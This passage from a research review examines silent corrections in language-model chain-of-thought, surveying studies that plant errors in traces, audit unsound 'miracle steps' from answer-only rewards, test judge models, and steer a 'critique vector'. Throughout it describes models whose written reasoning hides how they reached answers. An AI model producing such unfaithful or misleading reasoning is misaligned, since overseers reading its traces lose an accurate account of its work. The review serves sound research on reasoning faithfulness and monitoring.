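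| A failure in the main argument | 2 | The right direction for a frequency, argued from the wrong quantity |

Only the first row can include silent corrections. In the second, nothing later replaces the false claim, and in the third, the error doesn't affect the result. In the last row, the two models reached the right answer by luck. One question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when a player fits a mute. The model correctly said it falls, but reasoned from the loudness of the resonance. In the other case, a model wrongly treated two different values as equal. Both were below the threshold in the question, so its count of values below the threshold was still right.

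At most 8 of the 154 right answers, or 5%, were therefore silent corrections. The real number is probably lower. Yeadon and colleagues count a false claim as an error even if the model withdraws it two steps later. That rule suits their purpose, but it means the row also includes errors that a model repaired openly and errors in approaches that it tried and gave up. They have not released the text of the solutions, so outsiders can't check which of the eight were silent.

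The other audit looked at a much weaker model. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters by rewarding it only for right final answers. They then had four people examine its solutions to competition problems that reached the right answer by an unsound route. They sorted 131 flaws into six types:

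- applying a rule without checking that its conditions hold (34)
- a wrong method that happens to give the right number (22)
- generalising from a few cases (21)
- "miracle steps" (21)
- assumptions that the model never justified (18)
- errors that don't affect the result (15)

A miracle step is a jump to a correct expression that does not follow from what came before.

Only some miracle steps are silent corrections. In the main example, the problem asks for every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. The model tries two pairs and finds a contradiction each time. It then announces a different approach and writes down the correct pair without deriving it. This is a miracle step but not a silent correction, because the model rejected the earlier pairs openly. Gemini's jump from 22 to 28 is both, because it replaces a wrong value in the text with the right one without acknowledging the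 error.

Mang and colleagues also tested where such answers might come from. They made the model answer immediately, without any working, and collected its 64 most probable answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems on which the model had taken miracle steps, and for 63% of those on which its reasoning had other flaws. On one of the four sets of problems, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. The model clearly had some access to the answer before it reasoned in writing. Mang and colleagues think that memory of the training data is a likely contributor, though they describe the link as a correlation. The model could also often reach the right answer without working when its reasoning had other flaws, so this ability does not by itself produce a miracle step.

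This is much better evidence for recall than two half-remembered Putnam problems, and it comes from the same model that took the miracle steps. But that model is small and was trained in an unusual way, so the finding may not hold for the five models in the earlier search.

The rate also depends on how developers train a model. When Mang and colleagues stopped rewarding right answers and instead scored the whole solution against a list of requirements for that problem, miracle steps (unexplained jumps) fell from 175 to 50. Errors that don't affect the result rose from 67 to 118, because the model wrote longer derivations and had more chances to make mistakes. A count of right answers with faulty steps would combine both kinds of error.

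### How far to trust a model as judge

All of these counts depend on recognising faulty steps, which is hard even for people. In a pilot, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators read the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on exactly which step was wrong. Most of the disagreement came from exploratory reasoning, where silent corrections are likely to be found.

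False alarms are a serious problem when silent corrections are rare. In the audit by Yeadon and colleagues, the best judge was Anthropic's Fable 5, which flagged 73% of the solutions with an error and 4% of the clean ones when it didn't have the reference answer. If a judge with these rates read 10,000 right answers, 150 of which contained a silent correction, it would catch about 109 of them and raise about 390 false alarms, so fewer than one in four flags would be correct. The false alarm rate was probably lower for Arcuschin and colleagues, because MATH problems are easier to grade than frontier physics and their judge checked each suspected case twice. But false alarms could still account for much of a measured rate of 1 or 2%.

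Arcuschin and colleagues ran a check of this kind for their Putnam search. They gave the judge human solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which should contain no restoration errors. The judge's answers came within two of the full pattern for only one of 1,999 steps, where it had failed to follow a valid inference. The check went worse on the official Putnam solutions because they contain many typos, which the judge flagged as restoration errors. The Olympiad result applies to the nine-question method, but the doubtful examples come from the search behind the table, which used different prompts.

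A judge can also miss errors. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, took 720 correct solutions and changed only one number in the middle of each to a similar one, for example by swapping two digits. The altered solutions look much like silent corrections, with a wrong value, correct steps after it and a right answer. Three judge models accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions and 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference. These judges had to assess each solution as a whole, and a reasonable teacher might also forgive one wrong digit. The judge in Arcuschin and colleagues' search had to examine every step, which should help it notice more errors.

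It had a weakness, though, because in the pass that read all the steps together, the prompt included the correct answer from the dataset, and the search had already removed every solution with a different final answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested how a matching answer affects a judge. They took 177 cases in which a judge, working without any reference, had found the exact first error in a solution with a wrong final answer. When they told the judge that this wrong answer was known to be correct, it passed the same solution in 98 cases. When they gave it the true answer, it passed only 2.

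The same effect may occur in right answers with a faulty step, but the evidence is weaker. On average, eight judges flagged about 52% of the 24 faulty solutions without the correct answer and 44% with it, a drop that could be chance given so few solutions. For the eight solutions with exploratory or repaired errors, the share fell from 45% to 36%. Even without the correct answer, the judges on average missed about half of the errors that matter most here.

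Some judges do better, but on cruder flaws. Mang and colleagues tested how well Gemini 2.5 Pro detects right answers that rest on unsound reasoning, and it reached an F1 score of 0.90 against human experts' judgments. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of flaws found, and 1 is perfect. The solutions came from a small model and had obvious gaps in their arguments, which are easier to spot than one wrong number that no later step uses.

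The rates in the table could therefore be too high because of false alarms or too low because of missed cases. Arcuschin and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound because a judge can't find every error, but that would follow only if nearly all the flags were correct. This is hard to assume when only two of the five cases they printed are clear.

### Models that show only a summary

The table covers models that answer without a thinking section, but the strongest models now usually have one. Searching these models' reasoning for silent corrections is harder because many developers show users only a summary of the thinking text. Arcuschin and colleagues note that Google's interface still returned Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's thoughts at the time, so the Putnam search could include that model.

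A summary can make an openly stated guess look like a silent correction. On one Putnam problem, DeepSeek-R1 had to find the smallest upper limit for a family of functions. It calculated that one of them reached about 0.807, which is more than π/4 (about 0.785), and ruled out π/4. Later it wrote that the answer was probably π/4 because this was a competition problem, and it gave that answer, which is correct. A summary that left out the line about competition problems would show a wrong claim followed by the right answer, with no sign that the model had guessed against its own calculation.

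Summaries can also hide real cases, because a short summary tends to leave out a wrong step that the model silently dropped. The remaining steps would look error-free. A summary might also introduce a mistake of its own, such as a miscopied number, which the model's correct answer would then seem to fix. An outside researcher who sees only the summary can't tell these possibilities apart.

Asking for numbered steps, as Yeadon and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem. A model that thinks before it answers can fix its mistakes in the thinking section and then write a tidy solution, so a lack of corrections in the solution reveals little about the earlier reasoning. A wrong thinking section can also precede a right final answer, and Phan and colleagues counted such cases in unedited traces from open models. They could do this because open models such as DeepSeek-R1 print their thinking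 in full, so anyone can check whether a correction was silent in the model's own text.

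## Errors planted in ordinary chain-of-thought

To plant an error, researchers take a trace that a model wrote, change one step, delete everything after it and let the model continue. They then know which value is wrong and what it should have been, whereas in unedited answers they must first find the mistakes, and judges miss many. If the final answer is still right, the model has recovered from the error, and the new text shows whether it mentioned the error.

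### "Adding mistakes", 2023

The method goes back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), who called it "adding mistakes" in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. They split each trace into sentences and had a version of the model without dialogue training rewrite one sentence with an error. They then deleted the rest of the trace, had the dialogue model write a new ending, and asked it for the single most likely answer. Deleting the old ending matters because a model may otherwise copy an explicit final-answer line, a confound that Garcia describes in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026).

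In Lanham and colleagues' example, 30% of a people called Huhulians own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The question is what share of all Huhulians have at least four, and the answer is 7.2%. The planted sentence changes 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 20% of 30% as 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as picking the closest option, but 7.2% is closer to 6% than 4.67% is, so picking the closest option would have given the right answer without correcting the error.

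Lanham and colleagues measured how often the final answer changed after a mistake was added to the trace. Averaged over the positions of the mistake, the answer changed about half the time on AQuA (algebra problems) and about 7% of the time on ARC Easy (school science questions). Neither figure can be converted into a recovery rate. On ARC Easy the model scored 96% with or without a trace, so it could ignore the trace and any errors in it. On AQuA it scored only 43% with a trace, so some answers would have changed just because the model sampled a new continuation. The measure also doesn't distinguish unchanged wrong answers from unchanged right ones or record whether the new text mentions the mistake.

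The technique is still in use. Taşaltı and colleagues adapted it to test judge models by giving them solutions with one altered number.

### Recoveries sorted by hand

In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), Evelyn Yee, Alice Li and colleagues used planted errors to distinguish recoveries explained in the text from those that aren't. They tested GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 70B, all now several generations old, on school math word problems from MultiArith, ASDiv, SVAMP and GSM8K.

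For each model and set, the researchers drew 300 correct answers whose reasoning they had checked by hand. A program changed one number in the trace, usually by 1, 2 or 3 in either direction, and deleted everything after it. The model wrote the rest, and a second prompt asked for the answer as a numeral. The researchers then discarded cases in which the changed number did not matter, such as a step number, so a correct answer meant that the model had somehow recovered from the error. Between 196 and 295 cases remained for each combination of model, set and condition.

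Yee and colleagues tried to have a language model sort the recoveries but could not make it accurate enough, so three science and engineering undergraduates did the work. Each read a third of the responses, and they met weekly to compare their judgements. The undergraduates used five categories, which Yee and colleagues combined into two groups.

| What the model does after the planted error | Group | Does the text acknowledge the error? |
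|---|---|---|
| Comments that something is wrong, or openly rounds the number | Faithful | Yes, except perhaps when it rounds |
| Redoes the calculation | Faithful | No |
| States the right value straight away | Faithful | No |
| Writes something incoherent, then recovers | Unfaithful | No |
| Recovers with no visible basis | Unfaithful | No |

The grouping does not match the definition in the main text, where a recovery is faithful if the model explicitly identifies its error. Yee and colleagues justify the faithful group by its "clear acknowledgement of the error", yet they define two of its three categories by the absence of any comment. Those two categories are silent corrections in the sense used here, so the study undercounts such corrections. There is still a case for separating a recalculation from a value that appears without any working, because a reader can check the recalculation.

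The published rates don't split the faithful group, so they show only that the silent share lies between the unfaithful rate and the total recovery rate. That range is narrow for Claude 3 Opus, but for GPT-4 it is too wide to establish how often the model corrected itself silently.

### Larger errors

The first experiment compared two sizes of error, made by adding either 1 or 101 to the correct number. The percentages below pool the four problem sets.

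| Model | Error | Recovered | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1 | 76% | 56% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | +101 | 97% | 87% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +1 | 64% | 3% | 61% |
| Claude 3 Opus | +101 | 89% | 2% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B | +1 | 49% | 4% | 44% |
| Llama 3 70B | +101 | 89% | 16% | 73% |

All three models recovered more often from the larger error, which can produce a number that stands out as wrong, such as 116 four-packs to supply 60 yogurts. Claude 3 Opus recovered from between 58% and 68% of the small errors, depending on the problem set, and almost always with no visible basis. Its silent share for small errors is therefore between 61% and 64%. GPT-4's could be anywhere between 20% and 76%.

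Yee and colleagues conclude that whatever raised faithful recovery lowered unfaithful recovery, and vice versa. Llama 3 is a counterexample, since both rates were higher for large errors than for small ones on every problem set. Much of the rise in unfaithful recovery came from incoherent text. Llama wrote something uninterpretable before recovering in about 2% of cases with small errors and 25% with large ones, while recoveries with no visible basis rose only from 42% to 48%.

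### Signs that an error is likely

In the second experiment, the models had reason to expect a mistake. In one condition, the researchers replaced ten random characters (never digits) in the text before the error. In the other, they instead added a warning to the prompt telling the model to be careful to notice and fix any mistakes. The table gives the recovery rate, with the unfaithful part in brackets.

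| Model | No sign | Ten garbled characters | Warning in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77% (20%) | 87% (15%) | 82% (18%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% (65%) | 99% (98%) | 75% (60%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% (56%) | 68% (65%) | 58% (50%) |

With garbled text, Claude 3 Opus recovered from almost every error, and annotators found a visible basis for the recovery in only 7 of 974 cases. Yee and colleagues think the noise led Claude to expect mistakes. The noise may also have made the trace a worse guide than the question, so that Claude worked out the answer again from the question without writing down the steps. Both explanations predict the same text, so the text can't show which is right.

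The warning, by contrast, raised Claude's faithful recovery rate from 3% to 15% and Llama's from 4% to 8%, and it lowered the unfaithful rate of both. Llama's total recovery rate did not rise. Both models still left most of their recoveries unexplained.

### Where the error sits

Hand annotation is expensive, so the third experiment covered only GPT-4. It placed errors in three positions:

- **A copying error** changes a number that already appears correctly in the question or in an earlier step, so the model can look it up.
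- **A calculation error** changes a number where it first appears, so the model has to work it out again.
- **A repeated error** changes a calculated number in two places, so the text agrees with itself about the wrong value.

| Error | Recovered, by problem set | Faithful, pooled | Unfaithful, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95% to 99% | 66% | 31% |
| Calculation | 74% to 79% | 57% | 20% |
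| Repeated | 26% to 54% | 18% | 23% |

One of the copying errors was in a problem about a 10-acre farm that produces 5 tons of grapes per acre. The trace gave 7 tons per acre, but GPT-4 multiplied 10 by 5 in the next sentence and reached the right answer without mentioning the error. Its success on copying errors suggests that it used the question as well as the latest step, as it seems to have done in the banana example.

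Repeating the error cut faithful recoveries by more than two thirds but hardly changed the pooled unfaithful rate. Unfaithful recoveries rose on ASDiv (from 23% to 36%) and SVAMP (from 21% to 41%) but fell on the other two datasets, including GSM8K (from 27% to 14%). It is unclear why the datasets differ. More than half of GPT-4's recoveries from repeated errors had no intelligible basis in the text, compared with about a quarter of its recoveries from a single calculation error.

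A recovery rate based on final answers also misses partial corrections. In one problem, Carmen has $100, Samantha has $25 more, and Daisy has $50 more than Samantha. The planted error changed Samantha's amount to $123, and GPT-4 used that figure to calculate $173 for Daisy. When it added up the three amounts, it changed Samantha's back to $125 without comment but kept Daisy's at $173, so it answered $398 instead of $400. This counts as a failure to recover, although the trace contains a silent correction.

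Planted errors may also differ from the mistakes that models make on their own. Yee and colleagues looked at 74 flawed traces that GPT-4 had written without any planted error. Seven contained a calculation error that then propagated, and in six more GPT-4 tried to skip intermediate steps. As they say, this is preliminary evidence that the kinds of errors they planted occur naturally, but most of the 74 traces went wrong in some other way.

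### Do two mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery?

The argument for separate mechanisms relies on dissociation, a concept from psychology. A dissociation occurs when a change in conditions affects one behaviour but not another, or pushes the two in opposite directions. Researchers take this as evidence that different processes produce the behaviours. Yee and colleagues tested how each change affected faithful and unfaithful recoveries, and in most comparisons the effects differed. They conclude that models reason in two distinct modes, one that produces text a person can follow and one that reaches conclusions by internal steps missing from the text.

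These rates are limited as evidence because they depend on each other. Every response is a faithful recovery, an unfaithful recovery or a failure, so the three shares must add up to 100%. When GPT-4's faithful recovery rate for large errors rose to 87%, its unfaithful recovery rate could be at most 13%, so some of its fall from 20% to 10% was unavoidable.

A single mechanism could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model has one internal error signal, of strength s, and two thresholds a and b, with b higher than a:

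- s below a: the error goes through
- s between a and b: the model recovers with no visible basis
- s above b: the model recovers and shows how

Larger errors give stronger signals. If a model's b is low, many cases that used to fall between a and b now pass b, so unfaithful recoveries decrease. If b is high, more cases newly pass a than newly pass b, so unfaithful recoveries increase. One mechanism could therefore explain the opposite trends in GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

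To test this account, we can assume that signal strengths follow a bell curve, set the thresholds from the results for small errors, and shift the curve until it matches total recovery from large ones. The predicted faithful rates for large errors are then about 91% for GPT-4, 33% for Llama 3 and 16% for Claude 3 Opus. The actual rates in the table were 87%, 16% and 2%. A single signal is enough to explain GPT-4's result, but the account greatly overestimates the faithful rates of the other two. Claude recovered far more often from large errors than from small ones, but its faithful rate did not rise.

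The results for Claude, especially the garbled text, are therefore the best evidence that recovering from an error and explaining the recovery can vary independently. But a model could compute the right value by the same process in every case, and its writing habits could determine whether any working appears. The word "mode" suggests more than that. An alternative analysis in the same paper counts only recoveries with no visible basis as unfaithful. It reaches mostly the same conclusions, but it makes the unfaithful group smaller. Moving the uncommented recalculations out of the faithful group would be a more useful check here.

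### Implicit and explicit corrections in later models

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven models could recover from planted errors within one answer, with no second prompt asking them to review it. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A separate model, Llama 3.1 405B, then changed a number, an operation or a key phrase, and the first model continued from the altered text.

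On GSM8K, the three smallest models solved 88% to 91% of the problems without a planted error, but only 9% to 12% with an error planted in their own text. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B fell from about 95% to just over 40%, close to the 42% that Yee and colleagues found for Llama 3 70B on GSM8K with errors of 1 to 3. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell only from 96% to 89%.

Silver and colleagues give examples that range from implicit to explicit. In one, Cynthia eats a serving of ice cream a day for 60 days and buys it in cartons of 15 servings. The planted text has 20 servings per carton. Nemo 12B and Command R7B both divided 60 by 15 and gave the right cost without mentioning the 20. In another, Alex weighs 498 pounds and Grace weighs 125, and the question asks for their combined weight. The planted text subtracts, and Gemma 2 27B completed it as 125 − 498 = 623. This is a restoration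 error in the 2023 sense, because a correct value follows from a wrong operation.

Given a planted overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the rate in the problem was 1.2 and recalculated. Qwen 2.5 72B finished a whole solution with a planted 50% discount, then wrote that the problem allowed 30% and started again. Both models acknowledged the error. Ordinary models without reasoning training therefore make both silent and acknowledged corrections, but Silver and colleagues did not count how often each occurred.

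More recent models resist planted arithmetic errors much better. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the first steps of 100 GSM8K solutions, with one equation made false, such as 9 × 4 = 15. The accuracy of Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters fell from 95% to 39%, and that of GPT-4o mini from 98% to 73%. GPT-5.2 fell only from 99% to 92%, and Qwen3 235B from 99% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one point higher with the error than without it, which is not a meaningful difference on 100 problems.

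High accuracy can hide differences in how models handle a planted error. In one problem, Jethro has $20, Carmen needs $7 more to have twice as much as Jethro, and the planted text calculates Carmen's money as 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash recalculated it as $33 and noted that the earlier text had a typo. Mistral Large 2512 first wrote that it would review the solution and "correct any mistakes", then calculated $33 and the right total, but never mentioned the 89. It did not write that it would check for mistakes when the error was absent.

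Aravindan and Kejriwal infer that Mistral's model detected the error but couldn't pinpoint it. The model may equally have identified the wrong figure and not mentioned it. This correction is silent by the strict test, which requires the model to name the wrong claim and reject it, though a careful reader would still learn from the opening that something was wrong. Aravindan and Kejriwal report each model's accuracy but not how often each behaviour occurred, so their results can't show whether stronger models correct errors more silently or more openly.

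### Whose mistake it is

Gemini 3 Flash called the planted text "the partial solution", as if someone else had written it. That may have made it easier to criticise. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed the same error to a model in two ways, either inside the model's own answer or in the user's message. With accuracy meaning the share of final answers that are right despite the error, the gap is

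blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A blind spot of 0% means that the source of the error makes no difference, and 100% means that the model never recovers from an error in its own text that it could fix in someone else's. The average across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Llama 3.1 8B had a blind spot of 97% on errors in GSM8K solutions. After Tsui fine-tuned it on 5,306 traces, many of which contain corrections, it got 55.6% right with the error in the user's message and 36.3% with the error in its own answer, a blind spot of 35%.

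Ordinary models therefore often fail to correct errors they are able to correct. This matters when comparing recovery rates, because Silver and colleagues placed their errors in the model's own unfinished answer, while the models Aravindan and Kejriwal tested seem to have treated the text as supplied to them. This difference may explain part of the improvement between 2025 and 2026.

Models also used words that can acknowledge an error, such as "wait", "but" and "however", much more often when the error was in the user's message than when it was in their own answer, with 180% more of them on the GSM8K problems. They also corrected more errors in the user's message, so the count does not establish that corrections of a model's own errors are more often silent. When Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the error in the model's own answer, the blind spot shrank by 89%. Writing such a word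 can thus help a model make a correction, and a model that never does so loses some of its chances to recover.

The size of the blind spot depends on the planted errors. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the same models as the user's own mistakes, the models caught only 4% to 11%. Some of Tsui's planted errors also leave little room for a silent correction. In the simplest set, the text is a finished wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, which a model can hardly fix without openly contradicting itself, whereas in the middle of a long solution it can just write the right number in the next step.

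### Two answers to the same corrupted trace

Ali Saffarini's *Decorative Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested how eleven OpenAI and Anthropic models, ranging from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, respond to planted errors. For each of 30 problems, the study altered the model's own trace in four ways: a wrong calculation, a reversed piece of logic, a swapped fact and a deleted step. In each of the 1,320 trials, the model had to give one answer that followed the damaged reasoning and another worked out from scratch.

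The overall faithfulness rate was 56.1%, but Saffarini writes that the trace fails to drive the answer in "roughly a fifth" of trials, not the remaining 43.9%. Most of the gap comes from the definition of a decorative trace, which requires that the model's answer stay the same after the error and that the model be able to repeat the damaged reasoning on demand. Without the second condition, an unchanged answer might only mean that the model had not taken in the altered step.

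If 56.1% of trials were faithful and about 20% decorative, then about 24%, or a little over 300 trials, were neither. In these, the model presumably could not reproduce what the damaged reasoning implied. Deleted steps may account for some of them, since a quarter of all trials deleted a step and a missing step need not point to a different answer. This three-way division is an inference from the definition, but it makes the two figures consistent. The 43.9% of trials that were not faithful should therefore not all be called decorative.

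Neither figure is a rate of silent correction. The fifth comes closer, since in those trials a step was altered and the answer stayed the same. But that answer may have been wrong from the start, and the experiment asked for answers directly instead of letting the model continue the trace and checking what it wrote.

Saffarini's newest models were the most faithful, at 67% to 69%, against 35% to 42% for the smallest. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues had found the opposite trend, with larger and more capable models less faithful on most tasks. A difference between the tests could explain this. Lanham's model could ignore the mistake if it knew the answer, whereas Saffarini's models were told to follow the damaged reasoning, and stronger models are better at following instructions. The 1,320 trials also used only 30 problems, so they are far from independent.

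In a separate test, described more fully in the companion paper *Auditing Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness for Trustworthy AI*, Saffarini asked the models whether a damaged trace contained an error. They detected the error in 4.1% of trials with a hint and 1.5% without (about 54 of 1,320 and 5 of 330). These rates are surprisingly low for models this strong, given that GPT-4 had recovered from three quarters of small calculation errors two years earlier. When the trace was a template with numbered steps instead of the model's own paragraphs, apparent detection rose above 95%. Saffarini attributes this increase to the template, which let models match a piece of text without checking the reasoning. Because layout had such a large effect, the low rates may reflect the form of the question as much as what the models noticed. A model can also restore a value without reporting an error, as Claude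 3 Opus did in nearly every trace with garbled text.

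## Errors planted in reasoning models

A reasoning model can correct a planted error in its thinking section or in the final answer that follows. Phan and colleagues scored the two separately. Small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output almost never reached the right result in the thinking section, but most of their final answers on school problems were still right.

### A wrong thinking section and a right answer

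Phan and colleagues planted errors because natural recoveries were too rare to study. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the first few sentences of a trace in the style of a reasoning model, with an error in the earliest calculation where one was plausible. It had to stop right after the error without hinting at it. The researchers put this text at the start of a model's thinking section and let the model write the rest, including the final answer. Every model got the same openings, which covered the GSM8K test problems and 500 problems from MATH. A small judge model then checked the thinking section's conclusion and the final answer separately against the correct answer.

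Three of the four models tested were open Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They have 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (R1-8B, R1-14B and R1-32B below). The fourth was Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. After the planted false sum 3 + 4 = 6, R1-32B calculated 16 − 6 = 10 eggs and $20, then closed its thinking section. Its final answer reworked the problem from the beginning, with 3 + 4 = 7 eggs used, 16 − 7 = 9 left and $18 in sales. It did not mention the 6 or the $20.

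Phan and colleagues use the term "hidden self-correction" for runs with a wrong thinking section and a right final answer. Among the R1 models, it occurred in 55% to 78% of runs on GSM8K and 41% to 59% on MATH. The table gives its share of all runs, with and without a planted error.

| Model | GSM8K, planted error | MATH, planted error | GSM8K, unedited | MATH, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 41.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
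| R1-14B | 77.4% | 58.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 53.8% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 5.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The paper gives conflicting figures for Qwen3-4B on MATH with planted errors, 10.8% in the main text and 5.8% in an appendix. Either way, this model behaved differently from the others. Its thinking section itself reached the right conclusion in 42.7% of GSM8K runs and 81.9% of MATH runs, while the R1 models' did so in fewer than 6% of GSM8K runs.

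The 42.7% and 81.9% are upper limits on acknowledged corrections, because the judge looked only at whether the conclusion was right. If a model wrote 3 + 4 = 7 later in its thinking without comment, the run would still count as what Phan and colleagues call an explicit correction. They nevertheless describe Qwen3-4B as backtracking openly.

Yee and colleagues had already counted unacknowledged recoveries in ordinary models in 2024. The new finding was that a model can end a long thinking section with one number and then give a different one as its answer. In the problem about Janet's earnings, the thinking section ended with $20, but the model's answer was different.

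This pattern appears in at most 1.9% of unedited runs, but most unedited runs have no wrong thinking to recover from. Among unedited GSM8K runs with wrong thinking, the four models recovered in only 5% to 11%, compared with at least 55% for the R1 models after a planted error.

Phan and colleagues infer that models do not use their ability to criticise their own work when nobody has planted an error. A simpler explanation is that planted errors and the models' own errors occur on different problems. When a model goes wrong on its own, it has often misread the question or met something it can't do, so a second attempt in the final answer is likely to fail too. Planted errors mostly fall on problems the model can solve, since the R1 models got between 84% and 95% of the unedited GSM8K problems right.

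### Testing the controls

Arcuschin and colleagues suspected that the silent corrections they found came from models remembering test questions. Phan and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5 rewrite the GSM8K problems with new names, settings and numbers. For example, a problem about Janet's eggs became one about Carlos, who picks 30 oranges, keeps 6, juices 8 and sells the rest for $1 each, making $16. With errors planted in these new problems, the rates of hidden self-correction were 69%, 71% and 72% for the R1 models and 49% for Qwen3-4B. Two of the four models did better on the new problems than on the old ones. Recall of published answers therefore can't explain most of the pattern.

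A model might also recover by ignoring its thinking section and solving the problem again in the final answer. Phan and colleagues tested this by hiding the question, so the model had to write its answer from the faulty trace alone. The R1 models still recovered in 75% to 90% of the cases where they had recovered before. Phan and colleagues conclude that the models were not simply ignoring the trace.

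The control, which hides the question, shows that a model can get its inputs from the trace, but not whether it noticed the error. GPT-5's instructions required each opening to match the question up to the mistake, so the numbers that go into the false sum normally appear right beside it. With Janet's question hidden, the trace still gave 3 eggs for breakfast, 4 for muffins, 16 collected and a price of $2 each. R1-32B took these numbers from the trace and wrote 3 + 4 = 7. It may have detected the wrong 6, or it may have added 3 and 4 again without comparing the results.

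Another control forced the final answer to begin with "Based on my thinking above," to make the model rely on its trace. In the printed example, R1-32B followed these words with a full, correct calculation ending on $18. A reader would reasonably take $18 to be the result of the thinking section, which had ended on $20. Phan and colleagues describe the resulting drop in the recovery rate as slight, but on MATH the rate fell from 58% to 33% for R1-14B and from 54% to 32% for R1-32B.

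The researchers also closed the thinking section immediately after the planted error. The R1 models then answered correctly in 67% to 80% of GSM8K runs. On MATH, their rates of correct answers were within one point of those after a full thinking section that carried the error to a wrong conclusion. The models had done almost no thinking, so they must have solved these problems in the answer section. They may well have done the same in the main experiment, since the extra wrong reasoning made so little difference on MATH.

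Appending the word "Wait" to the planted text cut hidden self-correction on GSM8K by more than half, which Phan and colleagues attribute to models fixing the error in plain text. In their printed example, however, R1-32B wrote that something didn't seem right and that it would double-check, then repeated the error that Janet uses 6 eggs and arrived at $20 again. Its final answer was still the correct $18, so the model corrected the error silently after its written check had missed it.

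These outputs are silent corrections, but they don't show whether the model revised anything internally. One test would be to require the model to answer with only a number, much as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023. If R1-32B still gave $18 without being able to write 3 + 4 = 7, the right value would have to come from the model's internal computation. The paper's controls all let the model write out its working.

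### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues also looked for error detection in the hidden states. They used pairs of runs on 1,000 training problems from GSM8K. One run in each pair was unedited and had correct thinking, and the other had a planted error and a wrong thinking section. Both ended on the right answer. For each run, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens of the final answer. The critique vector at layer l is the mean difference over the N problems:

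vˡ = (1/N) · Σ [ hˡ(planted error) − hˡ(unedited) ]

A linear probe distinguished the two kinds of run almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.996 at the best layer. But the vector includes everything that differs consistently between the runs. Besides recovery from an error, the runs differ in whether the thinking section before the answer contains a wrong total, and in whether GPT-5 or the model wrote the opening of the trace. The design has no runs in which GPT-5 wrote correct openings, which would have isolated this last difference.

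To see what the vector represents, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier vector to score every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the vector promotes. For R1-32B at layer 57, they included "Wait", "however", "but" and a Chinese phrase meaning "but actually". For Qwen3-4B at layer 29, they were "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually", along with some punctuation and the fragment "oque". Similar words topped the lists at neighbouring layers.

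These words suggest doubt or contradiction, and a difference in writing style alone is unlikely to produce them. This result shows more than a probe alone could. But the average covers the whole answer, including the tokens after the model has written 3 + 4 = 7. By then the context contains both a 6 and a 7 for the same quantity, and a model that had only redone the sum could detect the conflict. The vector may therefore reflect a consequence of the correction rather than its cause.

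### What steering changes

To test whether the vector has a causal role, Phan and colleagues added it to the hidden states while the models wrote (α = 1) or subtracted it (α = −1). For each model, they tried every layer on GSM8K training problems and chose the one with the largest gap in accuracy between adding and subtracting. This was layer 13 for R1-8B, layer 21 for Qwen3-4B, and layers 28 and 44 for the two larger R1 models. The paper's main word lists come from different layers.

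In the first tests, ProcessBench and BIG-Bench Mistake, a model had to name the first wrong step in a worked solution it had not written, or say that there was none. Adding the vector raised accuracy by about 2 points on ProcessBench and by 1 to 7 points on BIG-Bench Mistake. Subtracting it lowered accuracy for every model on both.

In one problem, Gerald earns $30 a day for "an entire week" and spends $100. The solution multiplied his daily earnings by five, and R1-32B without steering treated that as a standard working week. With the steering vector added, the model wrote that a week has seven days, not five. For comparison, steering with the model's own input vector for the word "wrong" raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others.

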